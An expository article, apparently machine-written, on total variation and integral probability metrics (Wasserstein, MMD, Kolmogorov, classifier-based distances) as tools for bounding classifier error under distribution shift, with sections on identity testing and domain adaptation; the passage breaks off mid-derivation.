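# Integral probability metrics and total variation as distances for learning guarantees under distribution shift

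## Total variation, integral probability metrics and the inequality behind the guarantees

Distribution shift is a mismatch between the population a model learns from and the one it is used on, as when a hospital trains a diagnostic classifier on its own patients and a clinic in another city uses it. Most guarantees for this setting have the same form: if a model did well on the old data and the new data are similar, it will do nearly as well on the new data. These guarantees depend on how similarity is measured. Total variation distance (TV) is the classical measure and a strict one, since two populations are close in TV only if every event has nearly the same probability in both. Integral probability metrics (IPMs) are a family of distances that includes TV. Each one compares the averages of the functions in some chosen class under the two populations, and a small class can give a far more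 lenient distance than TV.

### The deployer's question

The *source distribution*, Q, is the distribution of the hospital's patients, and the *target distribution*, P, is that of the clinic's patients. A *loss* is a function f that measures how badly the classifier does on each patient x. In the simplest case, f(x) is 1 for a wrong diagnosis and 0 for a right one. If the loss averaged 5% under Q when the hospital validated the classifier, how high can it average under P?

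If the clinic had confirmed diagnoses for a few thousand of its own patients, it could measure the answer and would need no theory. Usually it has records without diagnoses, or no records yet. So it needs an inequality of the form

$$E_P[f] \le E_Q[f] + \delta,$$

where $E_P[f]$ means the average of f under P, and δ depends on how far apart P and Q are. This line turns up in many fields, as Kulynych and Asoodeh (2026), in *Integral Probability Boundaries*, point out. In fairness research P and Q are two population groups; in privacy research they describe a model with and without one person's record in its training data.

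With no assumption about P, δ is 95 percentage points, because the clinic might see only the kind of patient that the classifier gets wrong. Many results also assume *covariate shift*, which means that the distribution of inputs changes but the rule that labels them stays the same. The clinic's patients may be older than the hospital's, but a patient with a given record has the same probability of each diagnosis in both places. Then f(x), read as the expected loss on a patient with record x, is the same function under P and Q. If the labelling rule changes too, x can stand for the pair of record and diagnosis, and the mathematics below still holds. But then the claim that P and Q are close also covers diagnoses, so nobody can check it from unlabelled records.

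### Total variation

TV is the largest difference in probability that P and Q give to any event A:

$$TV(P,Q) = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)|.$$

Kulynych and Asoodeh give an example with three groups of people. Suppose the groups make up 70%, 20% and 10% of patients at a hospital, and 40%, 20% and 40% at a clinic. The classifier's performance within each group is the same in both places. TV is 0.3 because that is the largest difference in probability between the two places for any event. For example, the probability that a patient belongs to the third group is 0.1 at the hospital and 0.4 at the clinic.

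Two other calculations give the same number, and *A quantitative Heppes Theorem and multivariate Bernoulli distributions* (2022) states both for discrete distributions. One adds up the absolute differences in probability over all outcomes and halves the sum:

$$TV(P,Q) = \tfrac12 \sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)| = \tfrac12 (0.3 + 0 + 0.3) = 0.3.$$

The factor of one half is there because both distributions sum to 1. P's total surplus on the outcomes where it is larger therefore equals its total deficit on the rest, so the sum of absolute differences is twice the surplus, while the largest gap on any event equals the surplus itself.

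The other calculation uses a *coupling*, a way of drawing a hospital patient and a clinic patient together that gives each the right distribution. It finds the smallest probability, over all couplings, that the two patients are in different groups. The two lists of group shares overlap in 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7 of their mass. The best coupling puts both patients in the same group 70% of the time, so the smallest probability of a mismatch is again 0.3.

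For a loss f with values between 0 and 1, the change in the average is the sum of f(x)(P(x) − Q(x)) over all x. That sum is largest when f is 1 wherever P exceeds Q and 0 elsewhere, and it then equals the surplus, which is TV. So the clinic's loss is at most 5% + 30% = 35%. The true worst case is 20%, which occurs when every hospital error is in the third group, whose share quadruples. Adding TV to the source loss gives a loose bound when the source loss is small. For a loss with values between a and b, the gap is at most (b − a) times TV. *Information-Theoretic Causal Bounds under Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) uses this form.

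Covariate shift simplifies TV as well. When P and Q share a labelling rule, the TV between the two distributions of record-and-diagnosis pairs does not depend on that rule, a fact that *Structured Credal Learning* (2026) uses in a proof. In the half-sum formula, the shared rule multiplies P(x) and Q(x) by the same label probabilities, which add up to 1 for each record and drop out, leaving the TV between the distributions of records alone.

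### Integral probability metrics and the basic inequality

The TV guarantee covers every function with values between 0 and 1, including one that picks out the patients whose record number is prime. The clinic cares about a single loss, and it often knows something about that loss: perhaps it changes gradually with blood pressure, or it comes from a simple rule. An IPM puts such knowledge to use. Choose a *test class* F of functions, and define the distance as the largest difference between averages that any of them shows:

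$$d_F(P,Q) = \sup_{f \in F} |E_P[f] - E_Q[f]|.$$

According to the online notes *Integral Probability Metrics* (2025), Zolotarev first defined IPMs in 1984 as probability metrics with a "ζ-structure", and Müller gave them their current name in 1997. If F contains all functions with values between 0 and 1, the IPM equals TV.

The clinic's loss f need not lie in F itself. Define the *multiplier* of f, written $\rho_F(f)$, as the smallest factor by which F must be larger to contain f. In other words, it is the smallest ρ for which f/ρ lies in F. Then f/ρ is one of the functions over which the IPM takes its maximum, so its average differs between P and Q by at most $d_F(P,Q)$. Multiply by ρ, and the result is the inequality on which the guarantees rest:

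$$E_P[f] \le E_Q[f] + \rho_F(f) \cdot d_F(P,Q).$$

Subramanian, Sinha and Mahajan (2021), in *Robustness and sample complexity of model-based MARL for general-sum Markov games*, call the multiplier in this inequality the Minkowski functional. They use the inequality to bound how much players can lose by planning with an inaccurate model of their game. When no finite scaling brings f into F, the multiplier is infinite and the inequality gives no useful bound.

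Enlarging F increases the distance and reduces the multiplier. If F contains only f, the bound is exact but useless, because the distance is then the gap itself, which the clinic cannot compute without diagnoses. A good test class must be wide enough that the deployer can be confident it contains the loss, up to a known factor, but narrow enough that the distance is small and can be estimated from data.

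These are the common choices:

| Test class F | Metric | Multiplier of f |
|---|---|---|
| All functions whose largest and smallest values differ by at most 1 | Total variation | Largest value of f minus its smallest |
| Functions with slope at most 1 | Wasserstein-1 distance | Steepest slope of f |
| Unit ball of a kernel's function space | Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) | Norm of f in that space |
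| Indicators of "x is at most t", for every t | Kolmogorov distance | Sum of all the rises and falls of f |
| A class of classifiers | Fooling distance, among other names | 1 for a classifier in the class |

Different test classes can generate the same distance but give different multipliers. TV is the same whether F holds all functions with values between 0 and 1 or all functions whose values span at most 1. A loss that runs from 5 to 6 must shrink by a factor of 6 to fit in the first class, but it already belongs to the second, where its multiplier is 1. Adding a constant to a loss never changes the gap between its averages, so it should not change the multiplier either. The remedy, which the notes *Integral Probability Metrics* take from Müller, is to use the largest class that generates a given distance. The table's multipliers for TV, Wasserstein-1 and the Kolmogorov distance come from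 these largest classes. The MMD multiplier does not. It is the norm of f in the kernel's space, which can change when a constant is added to f, so it can be larger than the bound requires.

The Wasserstein-1 distance is the IPM over functions with slope at most 1, meaning functions whose values at x and y never differ by more than the distance between x and y. By the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem, it is also the least average distance over which one must move probability mass to turn one distribution into the other. For any coupling of X from P with Y from Q, and any f with slope at most 1, the gap in averages is the average of f(X) − f(Y), which cannot exceed the average distance between X and Y. This shows that the IPM is at most the transport distance, and the reverse inequality follows from linear programming duality. On the real line, the distance is the area between the two cumulative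 distribution functions.

**Maximum mean discrepancy.** A *kernel* k(x, y) is a similarity score for pairs of points. The Gaussian kernel with unit bandwidth, for example, is exp(−(x − y)²/2). Weighted sums of the curves k(x, ·), together with their limits, form a space of functions, each with a norm that measures its size and roughness. The unit ball consists of the functions with norm at most 1. The attraction is that the maximum over this infinite class has a formula,

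$$MMD^2 = E[k(X,X')] + E[k(Y,Y')] - 2E[k(X,Y)],$$

where X and X' are independent draws from P, and Y and Y' from Q. To estimate it, one averages similarities between sample points. Estimating the Wasserstein-1 distance takes a linear program, as Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009), in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification*, show.

**Kolmogorov distance.** When the test functions are threshold indicators, the IPM is the largest vertical gap between the two cumulative distribution functions. It applies to real-valued data, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses it.

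**Classes of classifiers.** Here F is a set of yes-or-no rules, such as all *halfspaces* (classifiers that label a point by the side of a flat boundary on which it lies) or all small decision trees. Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, call the resulting IPM the fooling distance and give it a concrete reading. Toss a fair coin, draw a point from P or from Q accordingly, and ask a rule from F to guess which. The smallest error rate that any rule in F can reach is

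$$\tfrac12 - \tfrac12\, d_F(P,Q),$$

provided that F also contains the opposite of each of its rules. With all possible rules in F the distance is TV, so in the three-group example the best conceivable guesser is right 65% of the time. The *discrepancy distance*, common in the theory of classifiers that move to new inputs, takes as its test functions the disagreements between pairs of classifiers.

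### How the distances compare

Every IPM satisfies most of the rules for a distance: it is 0 between a distribution and itself, it is symmetric, and it obeys the triangle inequality. But it can also be 0 between two different distributions, so mathematicians call it a *pseudometric*. For example, if the only test function is the indicator of "older than 60", the IPM is 0 between any two populations with the same share of people over 60, however else they differ. This is harmless for a loss that depends only on that indicator, but for any other loss the multiplier is infinite.

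Adding functions to the test class never decreases the distance, because the maximum runs over more functions. Every class of functions with values between 0 and 1 is contained in the class that defines TV, so every such IPM is at most TV. These IPMs include the Kolmogorov distance and the distance defined by any class of classifiers.

Wasserstein-1 needs a separate argument, since a function with slope at most 1 can take large values. If all the data lie in a set of diameter D, the function's values span at most D, so the Wasserstein-1 distance is at most D times TV, a bound that *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018) lists. Couplings give the same bound, because points can be paired so that they differ with probability TV, and points that differ are at most D apart. The bound fails without a finite diameter. For example, if 1% of the mass moves a distance of 1,000, TV is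 0.01 but the Wasserstein-1 distance is 10. Wasserstein-1 is therefore weaker than TV in this sense only for bounded data, and the constant D depends on the units of measurement.

In the other direction, if distinct values are at least some distance m > 0 apart, TV is at most the Wasserstein-1 distance divided by m, because any mismatched pair of values differs by at least m. For ages in whole years, a small Wasserstein-1 distance therefore forces a small TV. When data are continuous or lie on a very fine grid, the Wasserstein-1 distance can be small while TV is large.

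If k(x, x) is at most K, every test function in the unit ball that defines MMD takes values between −√K and √K, so MMD is at most 2√K times TV. For the Gaussian kernel, K is 1, so MMD is at most twice TV.

*f-divergences* are the other large family of distances between distributions. Each averages a convex function of the ratio P(x)/Q(x) under Q, and the best known is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Sriperumbudur and colleagues, who call them φ-divergences, proved that TV is, up to a constant factor, the only non-trivial f-divergence that is also an IPM. Every IPM is a pseudometric, and the only non-trivial f-divergences that are pseudometrics are those whose convex function consists of two straight pieces meeting at ratio 1. These are all multiples of the sum of |P(x) − Q(x)|, and therefore of TV. The trivial exceptions are a distance that is always 0 and one that is infinite whenever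 P and Q differ.

The theorem makes TV unusual. The basic inequality applies to TV because it is an IPM, but TV is also an f-divergence, so it depends on probability ratios and ignores how far apart the outcomes lie. Other f-divergences can also be used to bound TV. For example, Pinsker's inequality bounds TV by the square root of half the KL divergence, so a bound on KL divergence limits how much the average of any bounded loss can differ between the two distributions. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) uses Pinsker's inequality to get from KL divergence to averages.

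Papers define TV on scales that differ by a factor of 2, and mixing them can produce false bounds. Sriperumbudur and colleagues use all test functions with values between −1 and 1, so their TV runs from 0 to 2. *Nonparametric Inference on Unlabeled Histograms* (2025) uses values between −1/2 and 1/2, so its TV runs from 0 to 1. Below, TV always runs from 0 to 1, and the bound multiplies it by the full span of f. The notes *Integral Probability Metrics* also define TV from 0 to 1 but multiply it by half the span, which is correct only on the scale from 0 to 2. For the indicator of the event whose probability differs most between the two distributions, this gives a bound half as large as the actual difference.

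### Two points a hundredth apart

If Q has all its mass at 0 and P has all its mass at 0.01, every hospital patient has a blood marker of 0 and every clinic patient has a blood marker of 0.01.

The event "the marker equals 0" has probability 1 under Q and 0 under P, so TV is 1, its maximum. A threshold at 0.005 also separates the two, so the Kolmogorov distance is 1. The Wasserstein-1 distance is 0.01, because all the mass has to move 0.01. For MMD with the Gaussian kernel and unit bandwidth, the two within-distribution similarities are 1 and the cross similarity is exp(−0.00005), about 0.99995. The MMD is therefore the square root of 2 − 2 × 0.99995, about 0.01.

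With a source loss of 5%, the TV bound allows a target loss of 105%, which is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 100%. The Wasserstein-1 bound is 6% if the loss has slope at most 1, and 10% if the slope is at most 5. Most clinicians would prefer the Wasserstein bound here, since the difference between 0 and 0.01 should not matter medically.

The loss can change sharply over a small distance. Suppose it is 0 for markers below 0.005 and 1 for markers above. Its average is 0 under Q and 1 under P. The Wasserstein-1 distance is still 0.01, but the loss jumps, so its slope is unbounded and its multiplier is infinite. The MMD multiplier is also infinite, because the Gaussian kernel's space contains only continuous functions. Replacing the jump with a ramp from 0 at the first point to 1 at the second gives a slope of 100. The Wasserstein bound is then 100 × 0.01 = 1, which equals the actual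 change in average loss. The Kolmogorov distance gives the correct bound for the original step. The loss rises once, by 1, so its multiplier is 1, and the distance is also 1, which gives a bound of 1.

This kind of loss is common, because the error of any yes-or-no classifier can jump at its decision boundary. A Wasserstein guarantee about a classifier's smooth score therefore does not, by itself, extend to the yes-or-no diagnosis a doctor bases on that score.

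Two point masses can sit on either side of a threshold, but in many practical cases the data have a continuous spread, so few members of the population are close to the threshold. If one of the two distributions has a density of at most C, the Kolmogorov distance is at most √(2C·W₁), where W₁ is the Wasserstein-1 distance. *Fundamentals of Stein's method* (2011) uses this bound heavily. The proof replaces the step at the threshold with a ramp of width w. The ramp has slope 1/w, so its average differs between the two distributions by at most W₁/w. The people whose markers fall within the ramp add an error of at most Cw/2, and the best choice of w gives the square root.

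For markers spread evenly over an interval of length 1, C is 1. A Wasserstein-1 distance of 0.01 then limits the Kolmogorov distance to 0.14, so a step loss that averaged 5% can average at most 19%. This bound is much worse than 6%, but it is still a guarantee, and it requires an assumption about one of the two populations.

### How rich a test class is

The argument so far assumes that $d_F(P,Q)$ is known. In practice, the deployer has only samples and must use them to estimate the averages of every function in F at once. The number of samples needed depends on how rich F is, which theorists mostly measure in two ways.

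The *VC dimension* of a class of yes-or-no functions is the size of the largest set of points on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. Thresholds of the form "x is at most t" have VC dimension 1, because no threshold accepts the larger of two points and rejects the smaller. The class of all events on an infinite domain has infinite VC dimension.

*Rademacher complexity* also applies to functions with numerical values. Each of n sample points gets a random sign, +1 or −1, and the complexity is the highest correlation between the signs and the values of any function in F, averaged over the random signs. A rich class has high Rademacher complexity because it can fit pure noise. The complexity also depends on where the sample points fall, whereas the VC dimension depends only on the class.

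Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues (2026) show in *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models* that if a class of yes-or-no functions has finite VC dimension, its IPM can be estimated to any accuracy from a finite sample, whatever the distributions. TV, whose test class contains every event, has no such guarantee on an infinite domain.

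## Detecting from samples that the data have shifted

A clinic that has its patients' records, but not their diagnoses, can check whether the records follow the same distribution as the hospital's. Suppose each record consists of n yes/no features, such as "smoker" or "over 60", and the clinic knows the hospital's distribution exactly, say from a large registry. Computer scientists call this task *identity testing*. Given samples from an unknown distribution P, here the clinic's, a tester must accept with high probability if P equals the known reference distribution, and reject with high probability if the distance between them exceeds a tolerance ε. If P differs from the reference by at most ε, either answer is allowed. The number of records the clinic needs depends heavily on the choice of distance.

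### Two samples from one population

One estimate of the distance between P and Q is the distance between the samples' *empirical distributions*. The clinic's empirical distribution gives each of its m records probability 1/m, and the hospital's is defined the same way. This estimate fails for TV if the features are continuous measurements, because no value in one sample recurs in the other. The event "the value is one of those in the clinic's sample" then has probability 1 under the clinic's empirical distribution and 0 under the hospital's. The estimated TV is therefore 1 even if both samples come from the same population, no matter how many records they contain.

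In *On the empirical estimation of integral probability metrics*, Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2012) estimate total variation by optimising over the test function's values at the sample points. The best function takes its highest value on every point of one sample and its lowest on every point of the other, so the estimate is always 1, wherever the points lie. It is therefore not *consistent*, meaning that it does not approach the true distance as the samples grow, unless that distance is 1.

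Records of yes/no features behave the same way once there are enough features. With n = 50 features there are 2^50 possible records, about 10^15. Two samples of 10,000 uniformly random records form 10^8 cross pairs, and the chance that at least one pair matches is about one in ten million, so the plug-in TV is almost certain to be 1.

A better estimator cannot fix this in general. Sriperumbudur and colleagues cite Devroye and Györfi's theorem that, for any method of estimating the probabilities of all events from a sample, there is a distribution on which the method is wrong by more than 1/4 about some event, however large the sample. If P and Q both have densities, one can estimate each density by smoothing its sample, and the TV between the estimates converges to the true TV. But the clinic cannot tell from convergence alone how many records it needs.

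### Testing for equality in total variation

Testing is easier than estimating, because the clinic only has to separate one known distribution from all those far from it. But testing whether n yes/no features are uniformly distributed still takes on the order of 2^(n/2) samples if the distance is TV, as Bun and colleagues recall.

Detecting a large shift in total variation (TV) distance can take about 2^(n/2) samples, because of the birthday problem. Suppose P is uniform on a randomly chosen half of the 2^n possible records. P is then at TV distance 1/2 from the uniform distribution on all records. But as long as no record appears twice, a sample from P looks exactly like a sample from the uniform distribution. Only repeats can reveal the difference, since they are twice as common when half as many records are possible. Among N equally likely records, repeats start to appear after about √N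 draws, which is 2^(n/2) here.

For n = 50 that is about 33 million records at a fixed, fairly coarse tolerance. The number needed also grows as 1/ε², so ε = 0.1 raises it to roughly 3 billion. Continuous data have infinitely many possible values, so no finite sample is enough.

### Testing against a limited class of rules

Bun and colleagues keep the definition of identity testing but replace TV with the IPM of a class F of yes/no rules. In their motivating example, the features are uniformly distributed in the general population, and P describes patients with a certain disease. The tester looks for a small decision tree that picks out a subgroup overrepresented among the patients by more than ε. Such a tree would be a simple predictor of the disease. Differences that no small tree can detect do not count toward the distance.

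For each rule in F, the tester compares the fraction of sampled records that satisfy the rule with the rule's probability under the reference, and it rejects if any of these gaps exceeds ε/2. If F has VC dimension d, then with a sample of order d/ε², every rule's sample fraction is within ε/2 of its true probability under P, with high probability. When this holds and P equals the reference, no gap exceeds ε/2, so the tester does not reject. If instead some rule's probability under P differs from its reference probability by more than ε, sampling error reduces the gap by at most ε/2, so the tester rejects.

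For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, this gives 10,000 records, ignoring constants. The number of features matters only through d. Halfspaces on 50 features have VC dimension 51, so they need about 5,000 records. Even if F contains every rule that a polynomial-size circuit can compute, the number of samples grows only polynomially with n. The running time may grow faster, because the tester as described goes through every rule in F.

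If the tester accepts and F contains the loss, the basic inequality applies with multiplier 1, so the classifier's error at the clinic is at most its error at the hospital plus ε, up to the tester's small failure probability. Requiring F to contain the loss is demanding, though. The loss marks the patients whom the classifier gets wrong, so it depends on the true diagnoses as well as the classifier, and it can be far more complicated than a small tree or a halfspace.

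**Bounds for a particular reference.** The d/ε² figure holds for every reference distribution, but the clinic has only one. For a particular reference, Bun and colleagues give bounds using the Rademacher complexity of F on m points drawn from it. If this complexity is at most ε/16, about m samples suffice, plus on the order of log(1/δ)/ε² more to keep the failure probability below δ.

The difficulty in the proof is that the samples come from P, whose complexity might be high even when the reference's is low. The tester can estimate P's complexity from the sample itself by assigning random signs to the points and measuring how well the rules match them. If the estimate is too high, P cannot be the reference, and the tester rejects. If it is low, the sample fractions are accurate for all rules at once, and the tester can compare them with the reference as before. The same idea works when both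 distributions are unknown, provided at least one has low complexity.

Conversely, if the complexity on m points exceeds 4ε, and m is at least a constant over ε², every tester needs on the order of √m samples. To prove this, we draw m points from the reference and assign each to one of two groups by a coin toss. Because the complexity is high, some rule in F accepts the two groups at rates that differ by more than 2ε. By the triangle inequality, at least one group is then more than ε from the reference. The groups are interchangeable, so the first is far from the reference about half the time. We then give the tester a small multiple of √m random draws from the first group. These draws almost never repeat a point, and without repeats they look exactly like draws from the reference. The tester therefore accepts almost every time, though it should reject about half the time.

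This bound also recovers the number of samples needed to test in TV. If F contains every possible rule, every pattern of signs on distinct records matches some rule, so the complexity stays high until m is comparable to 2^n. The bound is the square root of that, or about 2^(n/2) samples.

The gap between m and √m is quadratic, and Rademacher complexity alone cannot close it, because each bound is nearly tight for some classes. For unions of k intervals on a line, the lower bound is √k, and an earlier tester needs on the order of √k/ε² samples. With k = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, that tester needs about 10,000 samples, while the general VC tester needs about 2 million. For certain other classes with VC dimension about d log d, any tester that works for all reference distributions needs on the order of d samples, so the upper bound is nearly tight for those classes.

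### Estimating MMD and the Wasserstein-1 distance

The plug-in estimate that fails for TV works for both MMD and Wasserstein-1, but its error shrinks at very different rates. With m points from each distribution and a bounded kernel, the error for MMD shrinks as 1/√m in any dimension. For data in a bounded convex region of d-dimensional space, Sriperumbudur and colleagues show that the error for Wasserstein-1 shrinks at least as fast as 1/√m for d = 1, log m/√m for d = 2 and m^(−1/d) for higher d.

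The MMD rate follows from a bound on the Rademacher complexity of the kernel's unit ball. If m points are given independent random signs, the highest correlation between the signs and any function in the ball is the norm of the signed average of the functions k(x, ·) at those points. The square of this norm is a sum over pairs of points. The terms for pairs of different points average to zero because their signs are independent, and the remaining terms add up to at most K/m, where K is the largest value of k(x, x). The Rademacher complexity is therefore at most √(K/m), which does not involve the dimension.

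The error in estimating Wasserstein-1 from samples depends on dimension because random points in high-dimensional space are far apart. In a d-dimensional unit cube, the nearest of m random points is typically about m^(−1/d) away. The estimated distance between two samples of size m from the same population is therefore also about m^(−1/d), although the true distance is zero. In 10 dimensions, halving this error takes about 1,000 times as many records, compared with four times for MMD. Even a million records leave an error of about 0.25, ignoring constants.

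In simulations with up to 100 dimensions, Sriperumbudur and colleagues found that the Wasserstein-1 estimate improved more slowly as the dimension rose, while the MMD error curves for 25, 50 and 100 dimensions appeared to coincide. The MMD result is not very reassuring, because the curves mostly show the bias of the plug-in estimate. This bias comes from counting each point's similarity to itself and is about √(2/m) with m samples from each distribution. The true MMD is much smaller. One of their examples uses a Gaussian kernel with unit bandwidth to compare two Gaussian distributions with variance 2 in every coordinate, one with mean 0 and the other with mean 1 in each. The MMD between them falls from 0.29 in one dimension to 0.0004 in 20, and is below 0.0001 from 25 dimensions up, even though the TV rises from 0.28 in one dimension to 0.89 in 20. An alternative estimator avoids the bias,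 but the distance it estimates is still tiny.

So a small MMD does not by itself mean that the populations are close. The basic inequality accounts for this by multiplying the MMD by the norm of the loss. In the 20-dimensional example, any loss whose average differs by 0.5 between the two populations must have a norm of about 1,200 or more. A clinic that has no bound on that norm gets no guarantee from the MMD.

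### Testing whether two populations are close enough

Identity testing takes exact equality as its null hypothesis, but a clinic's patients never match the hospital's exactly, so with enough data a sensitive test will detect a harmless difference. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?*, instead test the hypothesis that the distance is at most ε against the alternative that it is larger. They argue that raw MMD values are a poor scale for such a test. They ran a standard test of equality on samples of 50 from pairs of 30-dimensional Gaussian mixtures, where every pair had a squared MMD of 0.005. Some pairs were much easier to tell apart than others, and the easier pairs had larger norms in the kernel's space. The squared norm of a distribution is the average similarity between two independent draws from it, so it is large for tightly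 concentrated populations.

Their remedy, norm-adaptive MMD, divides the squared MMD by

$$4K - \|\mu_P\|^2 - \|\mu_Q\|^2,$$

where the last two terms are the squared norms of P and Q. For the kernels they consider, the result lies between 0 and 1. The correction is modest, because the divisor always lies between 2K and 4K. Two pairs whose squared MMDs differ by more than a factor of 2 therefore stay in the same order. Zhou and colleagues prove that, under a condition on the norms, their test rejects with high probability whenever the corresponding MMD test correctly does, and that it also rejects in some cases that the MMD test misses.

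Allowing a tolerance also rules out the usual way of setting the threshold. A standard equality test shuffles the labels "hospital" and "clinic" many times and checks whether the real labelling gives an unusually large distance. This works because the labels carry no information if P equals Q. If P and Q may differ by up to ε, shuffling mixes two different populations, so the shuffled distances no longer follow the distribution expected under the hypothesis. Zhou and colleagues instead set the threshold from the approximately normal distribution of their estimate when the true distance is exactly ε. They suggest using the distance between a known pair of datasets as ε, then testing whether a new pair is further apart. In their case studies, they use this to judge, without class labels, whether a classifier performs about as well on new data as on its training data.

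The test's null hypothesis, however, is that the populations are close, so with few records it will rarely reject even a large shift. A clinic that needs a safety guarantee should instead start from the null hypothesis that the populations are too far apart and require evidence that they are close. The VC tester does protect against missing a large shift, since with the required number of samples it rejects distant populations with high probability.

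### Training a classifier to spot the shift

Another approach is to pool the two sets of records, label each with its origin, and train a classifier to tell them apart. If it does better than guessing on held-out records, the distributions differ. The best possible classifier beats guessing by half the TV. Suppose a trained classifier is right on 60% of 2,000 held-out records, half from each population. With 95% confidence its true accuracy is then at least 57%, so TV is at least about 0.14. This calculation does not depend on the number of features or the complexity of the classifier, because the classifier was not trained on the held-out records.

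But the classifier's accuracy gives only a lower bound on TV, and the basic inequality requires an upper bound. A classifier that stays at 50% accuracy may have missed a shift that a better one would have found. The test can therefore detect a shift, but it cannot certify that the clinic's patients are similar.

Bun and colleagues show how training a classifier to tell the two samples apart can certify that the IPM is small, at least for a limited class F. Suppose the learning algorithm is guaranteed to have error at most ε/5 above that of the best rule in F. If the IPM is above ε, the best rule's error is below ½ − ε/2, so the learned rule's error is below ½ − 3ε/10. A held-out sample of order 1/ε² is enough to detect the difference from ½, so an error close to ½ implies that the IPM is at most ε. This argument depends entirely on the learning guarantee, which is available only for some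 classes and populations. The guarantee usually comes from *testable learning*, in which the algorithm may return no rule if the data look unsuitable. Ordinary neural network training has no such guarantee.

MMD and Wasserstein-1 estimates also give lower bounds on TV. Sriperumbudur and colleagues derive a sharper one by combining Wasserstein-1 with the *Dudley metric*. This is the IPM over functions whose largest absolute value and steepest slope add up to at most 1. If W is the Wasserstein-1 distance and β the Dudley metric, TV is at least Wβ/(2(W − β)). For the two point masses at 0 and 0.01, W is 0.01 and β is 2/201, about 0.00995, so the bound equals the exact TV, 1. But W and β differ by only about 0.00005 here, so with noisier data a small error in either estimate could change the bound greatly.

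### When total variation is affordable

Detecting a shift in TV from samples can be practical when there are few possible outcomes, because fewer samples are needed before outcomes repeat (the birthday problem). For example, testing the distribution of 1,000 diagnosis codes at ε = 0.1 takes about √1000/0.1², or 3,200 records.

A shift in TV can also be detected with a reasonable number of samples when both distributions belong to a family with a simple structure. The TV between P and Q is the difference between the probabilities they assign to the set of points where P's density is larger, called the *Scheffé set*. If F contains the Scheffé set of every pair in the family, the IPM over F equals TV within the family, so the d/ε² tester can test for a shift in TV.

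Bun and colleagues apply this to two families of densities on the n-dimensional unit cube. In the first, the density is a low-degree polynomial. The difference between two such densities is also a polynomial of that degree, so the Scheffé set is the region where a polynomial is positive. For degree 2 and n = 50, the VC dimension of these regions is at most on the order of 1,300, and testing TV at ε = 0.1 takes about 130,000 samples. Without such an assumption, no number of samples would suffice. In the second family, a decision tree with s nodes divides the cube into boxes, and the density is constant on each box. Overlaying two such trees gives a tree with at most s² nodes that describes the Scheffé set, and testing takes on the order of s² log(ns)/ε² samples.

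The test does not check whether the assumption holds. If the clinic's records do not come from the family, acceptance still bounds the IPM over F, but TV could be much larger.

Within such a family, the clinic can also learn the distributions themselves. It chooses the member whose probabilities on all the Scheffé sets are closest to the sample frequencies. If those frequencies are within η of the true probabilities on every Scheffé set, they are also within η of the chosen member's probabilities, because the chosen member fits at least as well as the true distribution. The two distributions then differ by at most 2η on every Scheffé set, and therefore in TV.

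Learning both P and Q can solve the covariate shift problem even when the two are far apart. Suppose that P(x) is at most B times Q(x) for every record x. Weighting each of the hospital's labelled patients by P(x)/Q(x) turns the hospital's average loss into the clinic's. If the clinic has estimates of P and Q that are each within η in TV, it can weight by their ratio, capped at B. For a loss between 0 and 1, the error is then at most (4B + 2)η, apart from sampling noise in the weighted average. Replacing Q by its estimate adds at most 2Bη, since no weight exceeds B. The capped ratio times the estimate of Q is the smaller of the estimate of P and B times the estimate of Q. This differs from P by at most (2B + 2)η in total, which accounts for the rest of the error.

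In the three-group example, the third group's patients get weight 4. If every hospital error is in that group, the weighted loss is 20%, which exactly equals the target loss, whereas adding TV gave a bound of 35%. But with B = 4, η must be below 0.003 to keep the error within 5 percentage points. And if the clinic sees a kind of patient that the hospital never treated, the ratio is infinite, and no weighting of the hospital's records can show how the classifier performs on those patients.

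## Moving a classifier from a limited class to new inputs

A guarantee is possible even for a kind of patient the hospital never treated, if the classifier is simple. Suppose it diagnoses a disease whenever a blood marker exceeds some threshold, and the true diagnosis also follows a threshold. A marker value that never occurred at the hospital usually lies between two values that did. If those two neighbours have the same diagnosis and the classifier is right about both, it must be right about the value between them.

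Researchers call the general problem *domain adaptation*. The learner has labelled data from the source Q and unlabelled data from the target P, and must choose a classifier h from a fixed class H. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a spam filter trained on the sorted email of existing users that must then work for a new user, whose email looks different. Below, $err_Q(h)$ is the source error of h and $err_P(h)$ is its target error.

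### The bound with total variation

Let $f_Q(x)$ and $f_P(x)$ be the probabilities that a patient with record x has the disease at the hospital and at the clinic. Then

$$err_P(h) \le err_Q(h) + TV(P,Q) + \min\{E_Q|f_Q - f_P|,\ E_P|f_Q - f_P|\},$$

where TV compares the distributions of records only. To prove it, replace $f_P$ by $f_Q$ in the target error, which costs at most the average of $|f_Q - f_P|$ under P. What remains is the average of $|h - f_Q|$ under P. That function takes values between 0 and 1, so its average under Q differs by at most TV. Taking the two steps in the opposite order gives the other average. Under covariate shift the last term is zero. Ben-David and colleagues state the bound with the L1 divergence, which is twice TV, so their version is looser than it needs to be.

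They find two defects in it. First, the estimation problem described above leaves the clinic with no number to put into the formula. Second, TV covers all events, while a classifier from a limited class can only be wrong on sets of certain shapes.

### Replacing events by disagreements

If the true diagnoses followed some rule in H, the patients whom h gets wrong would be exactly those on whom two members of H disagree. This suggests an IPM whose test functions are such disagreements, the *discrepancy distance*:

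$$disc(P,Q) = \sup_{h,h' \in H} |P(h \ne h') - Q(h \ne h')|.$$

Ben-David and colleagues work with twice this quantity and call it the HΔH-divergence.

True diagnoses rarely follow a rule in H exactly, so the proof uses h\* in their place, the classifier in H with the smallest sum of source and target error. That sum is the *joint error*, λ. Deriving the bound then takes three steps.

1. If h is wrong about a clinic patient, either h\* is wrong too or h disagrees with h\*. So $err_P(h) \le err_P(h^*) + P(h \ne h^*)$.
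2. Both classifiers belong to H, so $P(h \ne h^*) \le Q(h \ne h^*) + disc(P,Q)$.
3. Where two yes-or-no classifiers disagree, one of them is wrong. So $Q(h \ne h^*) \le err_Q(h) + err_Q(h^*)$.

Adding these up gives

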